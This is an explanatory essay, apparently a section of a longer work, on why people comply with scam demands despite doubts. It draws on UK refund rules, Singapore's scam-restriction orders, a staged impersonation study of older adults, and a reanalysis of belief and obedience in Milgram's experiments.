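In a case handled by the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a customer, Mr S, moved money from HSBC through another payment firm, converted it to cryptocurrency and sent it to an investment platform. Some time after Christmas 2023, he received an email saying that he owed tax on his profits. He expressed "some doubts and concerns" to a friend, but paid. Later his balance fell to zero, and he could no longer reach the friend, who had presumably been part of the fraud.

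Asking the friend was not an independent check. Hindsight may also have made Mr S remember his doubts as stronger than they were. But his admission that he saw a problem and paid anyway is more believable because someone seeking compensation has little to gain from making it.

Like the fees in the Spanish lottery, a tax demand can seem worth paying despite serious doubts because it is small next to the money promised. If the website shows a balance of £50,000 and the tax is £5,000, the compliance threshold is a 10% chance that the balance is real, so a customer who is 85% sure of fraud could still pay. Frontier cites evidence that victims may take up to 18 months on average to report investment fraud, which may give the fraudster time to make several such demands.

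Victims of romance fraud may also fear losing a relationship. If the partner is genuine, refusing to help him could end a real romance, and that loss belongs in G in the formula. Refusing may also end the daily messages and attention, which the victim values. This loss belongs in c, because refusing can cause it whether or not the partner is genuine. For a lonely person, c might be greater than a payment of a few hundred pounds, which would bring the threshold to zero. A threat to publish intimate photographs works similarly, because the fraudster can carry it out even if everything else he has said is false.

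The criminologist Cassandra Cross and two colleagues compared this with domestic abuse in *Understanding romance fraud* (Cross, Dragiewicz and Richards, 2018). They applied the concept of psychological abuse to interviews with 21 Australian victims. Psychological abuse can include isolating someone from friends, frightening them, or giving and withdrawing affection to get obedience. A sustained pattern of such behaviour is often called coercive control. This part of their analysis covered 16 victims, 12 women and four men (*The abuse tactics fraudsters use to break hearts*, Business Report, 2018).

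The comparison helps explain why a doubting victim might keep paying. Someone who has drifted away from her friends has fewer people to confirm her suspicions and more to lose if the relationship ends. The comparison also suggests that a bank should not expect one warning to undo the influence of months of daily contact.

However, the interviews came from a larger study in which interviewers had not asked directly about psychological abuse. Other victims may have experienced it without mentioning it, so 16 out of 21 is not a reliable rate. Without a comparison group of people who stopped paying early, the interviews also cannot show that these tactics kept victims paying. An abused partner usually knows who the abuser is, and may share a home or children with him or fear his violence, whereas a romance fraudster depends much more on a false identity. Mrs M recognised the scam after one meeting.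 A warning that exposes the fraudster can likewise remove most of his power, unless he also has a credible threat.

Sometimes someone else suspects the fraud but the customer does not. In another case before the Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman, a daughter told HSBC that her father was the victim of a romance scam. She had given him proof, but he did not accept that anything was wrong. The call handler said her father would have to report the fraud himself. HSBC's security system later flagged a £350 payment he tried to make and asked him to confirm that it was genuine. He didn't get in touch, so the bank cancelled it.

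### Refunds for victims who had doubts

Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and other payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally. They may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse a refund if the customer failed to meet the "consumer standard of caution" through gross negligence.

Under the consumer standard of caution, customers should take account of warnings, report fraud promptly, answer reasonable requests for information and agree to a police report. Only the duty to take account of warnings applies before the payment, as the law firm HSF Kramer's *Tackling APP fraud in the UK* (2024) points out, and the bank must prove gross negligence. The Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) calls this a "very high bar", according to FINTRAIL's *Details of new UK requirements*, and expects it to apply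 in a small minority of cases. Under the PSR's *The Consumer Standard of Caution Exception* (2023), the bank cannot use the exception if a customer's vulnerability materially affected their ability to protect themselves.

Suspicion alone doesn't disqualify a victim from a refund. A customer who trusted the fraudster completely but ignored a clear warning is at greater risk of losing the refund than one who privately thought the investment was probably fake but received no warning. A bank can prove what it showed a customer much more easily than what the customer believed.

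Victims had less protection under the earlier voluntary code, which began in 2019. Some banks refused refunds because customers had ignored warnings, according to Which?'s *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings*. In Mr B's case, which involved a payment a few weeks before the new rules, the investigator wanted him to bear half of the later losses because he had not researched the job offer enough. The new rules still exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts. Victims must also report a scam within 13 months, and many victims of investment fraud may miss that deadline.

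Frontier found no evidence that refunds had made customers careless. Many firms objected that they would, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023), and the objection makes sense in principle because an expected refund reduces L and so lowers the compliance threshold. Firms rejected 4% of claims by number, and about 3% by value, under the standard of caution exception. These low rates are weak evidence that customers were careful, because firms told Frontier that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims this way, while others never used the exception. A better reason to doubt the objection is that only 24% of consumers had heard of the policy.

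In the PSR's survey, 32% of the 109 people who had not sought a refund after a fraud said they thought it was their own fault. Victims who remember having doubts may be especially likely to blame themselves, though the survey did not test this.

The rules also give banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, since banks now bear much of the loss. One firm told Frontier that it had responded with clearer warnings, new detection models and a way to hold risky payments. Its losses were about 50% lower than it had forecast. Across the industry, losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rules than in 2023, and the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%.

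All firms came under the rules at once, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. But fraud fell most at firms that started with the highest rates, which had the most to gain from preventing it. Some fraudsters probably moved elsewhere. Losses on payments abroad, which the rules don't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The banks' trade body, UK Finance, argues that refunds are not stopping fraud and points to a 19% rise in 2025. But it counts scams when firms close the claims, so its figure includes frauds from before the rules began. The PSR planned a formal consultation on the policy for December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

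### Stopping people who insist on paying

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025, goes further than refunds. It lets police officers restrict a person's bank accounts if they reasonably believe that the person will give money to a scammer and that the restriction is necessary to protect them. Police may do this only after other attempts to convince the person have failed, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of the Protection From Scams Act* (2025). The factors they consider include whether the person has already paid and is still in contact with the scammer, according to The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025).

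An order normally goes to Singapore's seven main retail banks and blocks the person's transfers, cash machine use and credit. The person can ask the police for access to money for living expenses and bills. Each order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it up to five times, for a maximum of 180 days. The order stays in force during an appeal to the Commissioner of Police, whose decision is final. The test for issuing an order doesn't depend on whether the person privately suspects fraud, so an order could protect someone who firmly believes the scammer or someone who has serious doubts but can't bring herself to stop.

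The Standard's *Singapore banks on world first to stop cyber scams* reports that Sun Xueling, the minister who presented the law, gave the example of a 64-year-old woman who lost S$400,000 to a supposed lover. The police may well recognise a story that the victim is hearing for the first time. Delaying a genuine payment also does much less harm than allowing a fraudulent one, because a person can usually make the genuine payment later but may never recover money sent to a fraudster.

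Even so, delaying a genuine payment can do harm, for example by causing someone to lose a house purchase. The money also belongs to the customer. The Channel Islands Financial Ombudsman told one fraud victim, Mrs P, that a bank should generally follow its customer's valid instructions. NatWest had questioned her payments, and the ombudsman did not think the bank had to do more. The general rule leaves some fraud victims unprotected, but it also stops a bank from blocking a legal purchase merely because it thinks the customer is being foolish.

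Giving the power to the police raises different worries. Al Jazeera's *As Scams Soar Singapore Decides To Protect Victims From Themselves* quotes critics of the Singapore law who questioned whether the state would always use such powers well. Appeals go to the head of the police rather than a court, which does little to address these worries.

The police had issued only 12 orders by 15 February 2026, according to *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025* (Singapore Ministry of Home Affairs, 2026). Ten of the 12 people asked to withdraw money for daily expenses, and the police agreed. A less restrictive order might block large transfers but allow ordinary bill payments. The banks said this would require significant changes to their systems, and the government decided not to prioritise it.

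Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to about S$410.6 million. A dozen orders can hardly explain that fall, and ordinary intervention seems to have had a much larger effect. The police say that they and their partners helped victims avoid at least S$127.1 million in potential losses in those six months by intervening at various stages of a scam.

Of the 12 orders, nine were still in force in February. The police had lifted one because they no longer thought the person would pay the scammer. The other two expired after the full 180 days, so those two people regained control of their accounts whether or not they had changed their minds.

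## Older adults telephoned by an invented government agency

Yu, Mottola and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams*, staged a scam and recorded how people responded, rather than relying on the usual accounts from victims and banks after the money has gone. In late 2021 they contacted 644 people in the Chicago area, whose average age was 85.6, in the name of an invented agency called the "US Retirement Protection Task Force".

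The participants belonged to a long-running study of ageing. They had agreed to yearly assessments, but nobody had told them about the fake agency. The researchers posted each of them two letters, a month apart, about a possible breach of an account connected with their Social Security and Medicare benefits. The letters asked them to ring a freephone number or log in to a website. The 223 people with email addresses on file also received two emails. An agent then tried twice to phone each participant, to say there was suspicious activity on the account and ask whether a requested change was legitimate. The agent used this pretext to seek personal information, such as the last four digits of a Social Security number.

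The researchers sorted people by what happened on the phone:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No engagement (never spoke to the agent) | 441 | 68.5% |
| Engagement (sceptical and gave nothing) | 97 | 15.1% |
| Conversion (not sceptical, or gave information) | 106 | 16.4% |

Only 203 people spoke to the agent, and nearly half of them were sceptical and gave nothing. According to the paper's abstract, the other 106 engaged without scepticism, and nearly three-quarters of them gave personal information. By this account, everyone who voiced doubts refused. This agrees with the pandemic-scam study, in which suspicion and refusal mostly went together, and suggests that people who doubt an offer and pay anyway may be unusual.

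Seventeen people called the number in the letter or email, and 12 of them (71%) were in the conversion group, compared with about half of those who answered the agent's call. Some may have called because they believed the message, and others because they wanted to check it, but the number reached the same people who had sent it.

### How the researchers counted scepticism

Scepticism is linked to refusal partly because of how Yu and colleagues defined it. They counted people as sceptical if they questioned the caller's intentions or asked what the agency was, but also if they refused to cooperate or to give information. Someone who refused because they were busy would therefore count as sceptical. People can also refuse a caller they believe. An older person in Hong Kong, interviewed for *The use of IT-safety and coping measures against cybercrimes among older adults*, described getting "a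 call from the government", being asked for personal information, and hanging up for fear that it would leak.

The conversion group is harder to interpret. It includes anyone who wasn't sceptical, but also anyone who gave the last four digits of their Social Security number or confirmed that they had not changed their account, name or address. Someone who asked who was calling, disliked the answer and gave the digits anyway would be in the same group as someone who believed every word. According to the paper, 12% of all participants, or about 77 people, shared personal information, so roughly 29 of the 106 people in the group shared none.

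If x is the number of people who voiced scepticism and then gave information, the 203 conversations divide as follows:

| | Gave nothing | Gave information |
|---|---|---|
| Voiced scepticism | 97 | x |
| Voiced none | About 29 | About 77 − x |

The abstract implies that no sceptics complied, but the definitions allow for as many as 77 out of 174, or 44%. Leaving aside the circular definition, about 59 sceptics would need to have complied before sceptics gave information as often as everyone else. Voiced scepticism therefore probably went with refusal, but the experiment can't show how many people complied despite doubting the agent.

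It also misses people who kept their doubts to themselves, perhaps out of politeness, because they sound the same as people who believed the caller. And someone who asks what the Task Force is may be curious rather than suspicious.

Some of the information people gave was fairly harmless. Close to 5% of participants, or about 30 people, gave the Social Security digits, but many of the others may only have confirmed that they hadn't changed their details, which a suspicious person might reasonably think safe to say. The story also gave suspicious people a reason to answer, because denying the change could stop a thief if the call was genuine.

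The 441 people who never spoke to the agent may have been out, or may never answer unknown numbers. A few may have contacted the real Social Security Administration, which would have been the best response. People can also refuse to engage without spotting a particular scam. In interviews reported in *Engaging Community-Dwelling Older Adults in Research*, older people were wary of calls from genuine researchers because they feared scams. Some of the 441 may also have visited the fake agency's website. It had 246 visits, but the researchers could identify only 20 visitors, and they left website visits out of the grouping.

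### What a better experiment would record

To count people who both doubted the caller and complied, an experiment would have to record belief and behaviour separately. One listener could note each expression of doubt in recordings of the calls, while another noted what information the person gave, with both recording the times. This would distinguish people who questioned the caller and then gave in from those who answered first and became suspicious later.

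An interviewer could detect unspoken doubts by phoning participants within an hour of the call, before telling them about the experiment, and asking how likely they thought it was that the agency was genuine. Asking during the call itself might create doubt, so researchers could ask a random half of participants and see whether that half complied less. Some participants should also get a call from a real agency, to distinguish people who can detect fraud from those who distrust every caller. Yu and colleagues planned to discuss the experiment with participants afterwards, but the pandemic disrupted this, and the discussions were still under way when the paper came out almost two years later.

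*Patterns in Fraud Awareness* (Basaran Sahin, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2023 survey of 1,509 US adults. About 72% said a fraudster had targeted them at some point. Of those, 54% had interacted with the fraudster, and 34% of those who interacted, or 200 people, had lost money. The questionnaire had separate answers for losing money despite suspecting a scam and losing money without suspecting one, but the published brief combines them.

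The only answer listed for people who interacted but lost no money began with "I suspected it might be a scam", and 381 people were in that group. If nearly all of them chose that answer, at most about a third of the people who suspected a scam and kept talking lost money (200 out of 581). This upper limit is rough because people who had met several scams could tick several answers, and they were remembering events that might be years old.

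### What distinguished the people who refused

The sceptics in the Chicago experiment scored highest on a test of financial literacy, averaging 80% against 72.8% in the conversion group. They also scored highest on cognition, but clearly outscored only the people who never spoke to the agent. About 4% of the sceptics had dementia, compared with 14% in each of the other groups. The conversion group was the least aware of scams, averaging 2.55 against the sceptics' 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 7, where higher scores mean less awareness. Neither general trust in other people nor loneliness differed significantly between the groups.

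When the researchers excluded the 82 people with dementia, the conversion group still had the lowest scam awareness, but the differences in literacy and cognition were no longer statistically significant. Failing memory may both lower a person's score on a financial quiz and make them easier to persuade, without the low score itself making them more vulnerable. *Financial Fraud Among Older Americans* found that financial literacy did not significantly predict reports of investment or prize fraud in a national sample of 1,220 older Americans.

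Scam awareness is a more plausible cause, but Yu and colleagues only compared people who already differed in it. People who follow the news closely may know more about scams and also be more careful. To find out whether awareness itself protects people, researchers have to change it. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports that few had done so by then, but cites a study in which phoning past victims to warn them about particular scams increased their resistance. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes a later experiment in which researchers assigned more than 1,000 people to one of four online training programmes. The only one that worked had people practise on simulated scam emails. This is good evidence that practice helps people recognise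 a scam, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a caller they only half believed.

### People who met real scams

The FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees US brokerage firms, worked on the Chicago experiment and has also studied people who encountered real scams. For *Exposed to Scams*, DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) surveyed 1,408 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. Of these, 47% had not engaged with the scammer, 30% had engaged without losing money, and 23% had lost money. The invitation went to more than 90,000 people, so those who replied may not be typical even of people who report scams.

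Among those who engaged but lost nothing, 71% said they had escaped because something felt wrong, by far the most common reason. The researchers did not ask victims whether anything had felt wrong. If 71% of victims had also said yes, the feeling would have made no difference. Some respondents certainly had doubts and carried on. One suspected a scam "very early on" but ignored the feeling, and another wished they had done some research "before making the purchase".

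People who avoid a loss don't always do so because they were suspicious. For *Exposed to Scams* (Honick, DeLiema and colleagues, 2021), the foundation also interviewed 17 people, ten of whom had lost money. One, a swimming coach called Tyler in the report, received a cheque for much more than his usual fee, with a request to wire part of it to a travel agent. He found this odd and asked his friends, who told him he had nothing to lose. He went to a shop to send the money, but a Western Union employee spotted the fraud. Tyler tried to send the money despite suspecting a scam, but a survey that counts only losses would group him with the people who escaped.

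Another interviewee, Karl, received a cheque for $2,950 for work as a mystery shopper. He was to keep $350 and wire the rest to various addresses. He wondered whether it was too good to be true, so he rang his bank, which told him the cheque had cleared. He wired the $2,600, and the bank later took back the full $2,950 because the cheque was fake. Karl's call to the bank didn't expose the fraud because "cleared" meant only that he could spend the money, and a bank can take weeks to detect a fake cheque.

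An outsider rescued Tyler, but it is unclear how often such interventions work. In the 2019 survey, 20% of those who engaged said that an organisation had tried to intervene, and 51% of that group avoided losing money. DeLiema and colleagues call this promising, although about 57% of everyone who engaged avoided a loss. Interventions probably come when a person is already about to pay, so they may still have prevented many losses. The survey can't show how many, because it doesn't compare people who had reached the same point.

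Scammers also prepare answers to people's doubts. Honick and colleagues interviewed two young men in India who had posed as officials of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Between 75% and 80% of the people who returned their recorded messages cursed at them, but the men had answers ready for the rest. If someone objected that the IRS never phones taxpayers, they said they belonged to its investigation department. If someone asked why a tax bill had to be paid in gift cards, they said the case had blocked that person from the normal payment system. The agent in the Chicago experiment used no such pressure, so many of the 97 sceptics may have met no real resistance when they refused. Yu and colleagues think a real fraudster would have had more success.

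### Respect for authority

Honick and colleagues suggested that general beliefs, which they call "mental frames", affect how people respond to scams. Their "compliance" frame concerns how far people feel bound to obey rules and authorities. They contrast Jackie, a 19-year-old student who bought gift cards for a fake IRS official, with Lauren, who hangs up on such callers. According to CBS News, Jackie said the caller had demanded $500 and threatened a $75,000 lawsuit, and she explained, "You don't want to mess with the IRS."

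If she took the threat at face value, her compliance threshold was 500/75,500, or about 0.7%, so she could have paid despite serious doubts, but nothing in her account shows that she had any. Lauren knew that the IRS does not phone people to threaten arrest. The two women may have differed more in what they knew about tax collection than in their respect for authority.

A later report in the same series, *Exposed to Scams* (DeLiema, Fletcher and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea on 3,087 US adults, 19% of whom had lost money to a scam in the past year. The researchers measured the compliance frame with an established questionnaire about attitudes to authority and found no relationship with losing money. Two other beliefs predicted losses. After adjusting for age, income and other characteristics, the researchers estimated that 21% of people who believed most strongly that one person's gain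 is another's loss had been victims, compared with 14% of those who believed it least. The figures were the same for the belief that the world is unfair. The researchers had expected people who believed the world is just to be at greater risk, but losing money to a scammer could easily make the world seem less fair.

The result for compliance counts against the theory that scam victims are simply obedient people, but it doesn't rule out obedience as a cause in particular scams. The survey combined government impostors with fake lotteries, romances and investments, where respect for authority may hardly matter. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) analysed the 2019 survey by type of scam and found that people who responded to a threatening scam were more likely to lose money if the scammer had seemed official. Victims may exaggerate how official the scammer seemed to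 explain why they paid. Still, someone who says on a questionnaire that citizens should question authority may find it much harder to question a supposed official who is threatening arrest over the phone.

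## Volunteers in Milgram's obedience experiments who doubted the shocks

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram ran experiments at Yale University in which an authority in the same room told volunteers to give a stranger electric shocks. Many obeyed even after the stranger protested. The shocks were fake, and the volunteers who suspected this were more likely to obey than the others, whereas people who suspect a fraud usually refuse.

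### The experiment

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes one version of the experiment, in which 40 men aged 20 to 50 answered an appeal for help with a study of memory and learning. Each met what appeared to be a second volunteer, a mild-mannered accountant who was secretly working for Milgram. The two drew slips of paper to decide who would be the teacher and who the learner. Both slips said "Teacher", so the accountant always became the learner.

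A biology teacher in a grey technician's coat played the experimenter. He strapped the learner into a chair in the next room, attached an electrode to his wrist, and said the shocks could be extremely painful but would cause no permanent damage. The volunteer, who had the role of teacher, then sat at a machine with 30 switches running from 15 to 450 volts and received a real 45-volt shock as a sample. He tested the learner on word pairs and had to give a stronger shock for each wrong answer.

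At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall and stopped answering. He pounded again at 315 volts, and after that the teacher heard nothing from him. The experimenter told the teacher to treat silence as a wrong answer. If the teacher balked, the experimenter had four set replies, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". He ended the session if the teacher still refused.

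Nobody stopped before 300 volts, and 26 of the 40 volunteers went to 450. Milgram had asked 14 psychology students to predict the result, and on average they expected about one person in a hundred to go that far.

Milgram went on to test about 780 people in many variations of the experiment, and obedience differed widely between them. When the teacher had to push the learner's hand onto a metal plate to shock him, 30% obeyed to the end, according to *Milgram revisited* (Smeulers, 2020), a review of what researchers have found in Milgram's archive.

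### What the volunteers believed

Milgram wrote in 1963 that, with few exceptions, the men were convinced the shocks were real and extremely painful. They later rated how painful the last few had been for the learner, averaging 13.42 on a 14-point scale. Many had sweated, trembled or stuttered, and 14 had laughed nervously.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The question about pain presupposed that the learner had received shocks, so a man who thought he had not would have had to reject the question or choose "Not at all painful". The volunteers' nervousness doesn't prove they believed the shocks were real either. Grzyb and Dolinski (2025), in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, note that people also become very stressed in virtual-reality versions of the experiment, where the learner is a computer-generated figure.

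Some volunteers' later reactions are more convincing. Smeulers, citing the historian Gina Perry, reports that Milgram let about three-quarters of the volunteers leave without learning that the shocks were fake. One man recalled a night of cold sweats and nightmares because he feared he had killed the learner. Another said he had checked the death notices in the newspapers for at least two weeks, so he can't have been sure that the learner was unharmed.

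Months after the sessions, Milgram sent his volunteers a questionnaire that asked what they had believed at the time. About 370 people who had refused at some point and 290 who had gone to the end answered this question. He published the totals in 1974:

| Belief during the experiment | Refused at some point | Went to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Fully believed the learner was getting painful shocks | 62.5% | 47.9% |
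| Had some doubts, but thought he probably was | 22.6% | 25.9% |
| Wasn't sure | 6.0% | 6.2% |
| Thought he probably or certainly was not | 8.9% | 20.0% |

Milgram stressed that most people had believed in the shocks. But his assistant Taketo Murata compared, for each variation, the shocks given by people who fully believed with those given by everyone else. Milgram never published this analysis. Perry found it in the archive and reanalysed it with Augustine Brannigan, Richard Wanner and Henderikus Stam in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, using 656 questionnaires. In 18 of 23 variations, the full believers stopped at a lower shock level on average than the others.

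If belief made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in this direction would occur about once in 190 tries. Comparing people within each variation also deals with a problem in the totals. Moving the learner closer, for instance, might make his pain more convincing and also make people refuse for other reasons, such as having to look at him. However, each variation had fewer than 30 questionnaires on average, so no single variation provides much evidence.

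In Milgram's totals, about 38% of full believers went to the end, compared with about 52% of everyone else. In an interview for *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram's experiments cast doubt on his claims about obedience* (Dolan, 2019), Perry said that volunteers who believed the learner was in pain were "two and a half more times ..." to refuse. That can't be a ratio of rates, because 62% of full believers refused, and so did about 36% of those who thought the shocks were probably or certainly fake. It is probably a ratio of odds, which looks larger than a ratio of rates when the outcome is common.

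So belief mattered, but disbelief can't explain most of the obedience. Nearly three-quarters of those who went to the maximum of 450 volts said they had thought the shocks were probably or definitely real. In one variation, where the volunteers could hear the learner's protests, 60% of those who fully believed the shocks were real went to the maximum.

### Doubts or excuses

The questionnaire has the same weakness as interviews with fraud victims, because people answered it after learning that the shocks were fake. Hindsight bias may have made all of them remember more doubt than they had felt. Those who had obeyed also had a motive to say they had doubted, because it made them look less cruel. Those who had refused had the opposite motive, since refusing to hurt someone is more admirable if the pain seems real.

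The difference in belief between obedient and disobedient volunteers would disappear if only about 42 of the 290 obedient ones, or one in seven, had fully believed in the shocks but later claimed some doubt. Milgram similarly thought that some people had persuaded themselves afterwards that nobody was hurt. He noted that a volunteer who denied that the shocks were painful might still refuse to try a stronger one himself.

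Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to recordings of 91 interviews held straight after the sessions, 46 of them with people who had gone to the end. Jarrett (2017) reports in *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* that 72% of those 46 volunteers said at least once that the learner had not really been harmed. Just under 60% said they had been following instructions, and around 10% said they were fulfilling a contract. Many gave more than one reason.

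These people had much less time to revise their memories. But they had just kept shocking a man after he fell silent, and they were being questioned by the actor who had played the experimenter, so they had a strong reason to make excuses. An interview a few minutes after the act can't show whether a belief guided someone's actions or was adopted afterward for comfort.

The 72% also combines different beliefs. One man said, "If it was that serious you woulda stopped me." Another "just figured that somebody had let him out". Neither man claimed that the shocks had been fake from the start. The first trusted the experimenter to prevent serious harm, so on this evidence he wasn't suspicious. A volunteer could also fully believe that the learner was in pain, which was the belief the questionnaire measured, and still believe the experimenter's promise that the learner would come to no harm.

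Later experiments make it harder to attribute obedience to disbelief. David Rosenhan repeated the study at Swarthmore College and had an independent interviewer press volunteers on whether they had really been deceived. Independent judges decided that 60% had thoroughly accepted the situation as real, and 85% of those had obeyed to the end. His volunteers were younger than Milgram's, which may explain the higher rate of obedience. The interviewer's persistence may also have led some people to claim suspicions they had never had.

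Grzyb and Dolinski ran a shorter version of Milgram's experiment in Poland that ended at 150 volts, well short of his 450. None of their 80 participants doubted that they were shocking a real person, and 67 pressed every switch they were told to. The lack of doubt is less surprising given that the researchers had screened out people who knew about psychology experiments and replaced a woman who had heard of a similar study. Still, suspicion of a hoax does not explain why these participants obeyed.

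*True believers* (Doris, Niemi and Machery, 2024) concludes that disbelief cannot easily explain how people behaved in Milgram's experiments and their many replications, and that it fits badly with what participants said about the experience. This seems right as a reply to the claim that volunteers generally saw through the hoax. It is also compatible with the more modest finding that those who fully or partly saw through it were more willing to continue.

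### Why doubt favoured obedience

Like a bank customer who suspects a fraud, a volunteer who suspected a hoax thought that someone was deceiving him. But if he was right, nobody was getting hurt and he could safely carry on, whereas a customer who is right will lose her money by complying.

In the compliance threshold, a request has to seem genuine enough to be worth the risk. Milgram's volunteers faced the reverse. Let q be the chance that the learner is really being hurt, H how bad it would be to hurt him, and c the cost of refusing, which here includes confronting the experimenter and spoiling his study. Leaving aside any good the research might do, continuing is the better choice when

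qH < c, or **q < c/H**

A volunteer has more reason to stop if he thinks the shocks are more likely to be real. If he thinks hurting the learner would be ten times as bad as walking out, he should continue only when he puts the chance of real shocks below 10%.

Few of the obedient volunteers can have been that sceptical. About 26% said they had some doubts but thought the shocks were probably real, so for them q was above a half. Continuing made sense for them only if refusing seemed more than half as bad as hurting the learner. Some may have felt that way while the experimenter was urging them on, even if they would have found the comparison absurd the next day. Their doubts may also have had little to do with the decision.

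Volunteers who doubted the shocks had a reason to continue, but a suspicion that the request was improper was a reason to stop. A volunteer might, for example, have thought that the shocks were real and that the experimenter was reckless or breaking the university's rules. Someone could have both suspicions at once, and a questionnaire that asked only "Were you suspicious?" would not distinguish them. Research on fraud has a similar problem when a victim says that "something felt wrong" but nobody asks what. The victim may have distrusted the bank, for example, which makes a customer more likely to pay a fraudster.

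A volunteer who wasn't sure could also have tried to find out. In one session Milgram recorded, a man who had reached 375 volts said that something had happened to the learner. Rather than checking himself, he asked the experimenter, who was giving the orders, to look in on the learner. "Not once we've started," the experimenter replied. The man asked again, then asked whether the experimenter accepted all responsibility. The experimenter said he did, and the man went on to 450 volts.

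### Giving up responsibility

Milgram's own explanation was that people can enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes and no longer feel responsible for what they do. The man who asked about responsibility seems a good example, as do the volunteers who told the interviewer they had been following instructions.

The data on whether volunteers believed the shocks were real count against a strong version of Milgram's agentic state theory. If a volunteer had handed his judgement to the experimenter, his belief that the learner was in pain should hardly have affected his obedience. Milgram could reply that the agentic state was never complete. He thought the learner's suffering put volunteers under strain, and that enough strain led them to disobey. Volunteers who fully believed in the shocks would feel more strain. But this reply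 makes the theory harder to test, because it can then explain both obedience and refusal.

Milgram also asked volunteers to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering between the experimenter, the learner and themselves. Those who had refused held themselves mainly responsible. Those who had obeyed blamed the experimenter only slightly more than themselves, a smaller difference than the theory of the agentic state would suggest. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend the theory, point out that people may feel responsible afterwards without having felt so while pressing the switches. Smeulers writes that researchers generally find the agentic state unconvincing.

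### Serving science

The psychologists Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that the volunteers obeyed because they identified with the experimenter and thought the research was worthwhile. They call this "engaged followership". On this view, a volunteer who went to 450 volts knew what he was doing and thought it served a good cause.

Obedience fell when the experiment looked less scientific, to 48% in commercial premises in Bridgeport and to 20% when the person giving the orders had no academic affiliation, as *Engaged followership and toxic science* points out. Haslam, Reicher and colleagues also found that many volunteers later told Milgram they were glad to have taken part in important research. But he had already explained the study to them by then, and they may have got this justification from him.

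Interviews straight after the sessions give the theory less support. Only 11 of the 46 obedient volunteers mentioned the importance of the experiment, and only six of the 91 people interviewed used the words "science" or "scientific". Someone who thinks nobody is being harmed also doesn't need a noble cause to justify giving the shocks. Grzyb and Dolinski cite another study in which people obeyed just as much when the experiment was presented as a commercial marketing test instead of memory research.

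Haslam and Reicher defend their theory of engaged followership in their reply, *A truth that does not always speak its name* (Haslam and Reicher, 2018), arguing that Hollander and Turowetz's findings from the interviews confirm and extend it. The two accounts are easier to combine than they first appear. People who admire science may for that reason trust a scientist not to let anyone come to harm, and may never mention science when they explain why they carried on. But if the accounts are combined this way, almost any statement of trust could count as evidence for engaged followership.

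*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study of the session tapes by Kaposi and Sumeghy, published in *Political Psychology*. It reports that volunteers who seemed to obey broke the rules of the memory test most of the time. The rules told the teacher to read out a word and four possible answers, wait for the learner's choice, announce the voltage and only then give a shock. Giving the shocks but botching the test doesn't help anyone learn about memory, so the tapes also make it harder to see these volunteers as followers of science or as instruments of the experimenter's wishes.

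Volunteers could have broken the rules for several reasons. Milgram had noticed some who stressed the right answer as they read it out, or touched the switch so lightly that the shock lasted a tenth of the usual time. They were presumably trying to spare the learner, which would make little sense if they were sure he felt nothing. Others read the words loudly enough to drown out his protests. But a man who had decided that the experiment was a sham also had no reason to run the test properly. Matching each recording to the same man's questionnaire would help separate distress from disbelief. If full believers broke as many rules as sceptics did, distress would be the more likely cause.

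### Trusting the experimenter

Hollander and Turowetz prefer an explanation based on trust, set out in *Normalizing trust* (2017). The volunteers were in a confusing position, because the learner wanted them to stop and a calm scientist wanted them to go on. In an article for Hachette Learning, Hollander and Turowetz suggest that obedient volunteers dealt with this by treating the situation as normal and acting as if the learner was not "really" being harmed. At a respectable university, the volunteers could reasonably assume that someone was looking after him.

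The assumption that the experimenter knew the learner was safe fits the belief data best. It explains why people who were less convinced of the learner's pain gave more shocks, and how someone could hear pounding on a wall and still think that things were under control. It also explains the lower obedience in Bridgeport, where the volunteers had less reason to trust the people in charge. The experimenter did know that the learner was safe, but the volunteers could not have told him from one who was really hurting people, and their trust would have led them to obey either one.

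Trust explains less about the volunteers who feared they had killed someone, because they went on without being confident that the experimenter had things under control. The discomfort of refusing may have mattered more to them. Milgram wrote that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they refused the experimenter to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski report an analysis that divided Milgram's variations of the experiment by whether a volunteer had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, about 55% obeyed to the end in the variations that required a confrontation, compared with 11% in the others. The variations differed in other ways too, so fear of confrontation may not explain the whole gap. But obedience also dropped sharply when the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone.

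## Nurses and restaurant staff who obeyed an unknown caller

In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues reported an experiment in which a stranger phoned nurses with a dangerous order, and nearly all of them set out to follow it. Orders given by telephone had been far less effective in Milgram's experiments.

### An order from "Dr Smith"

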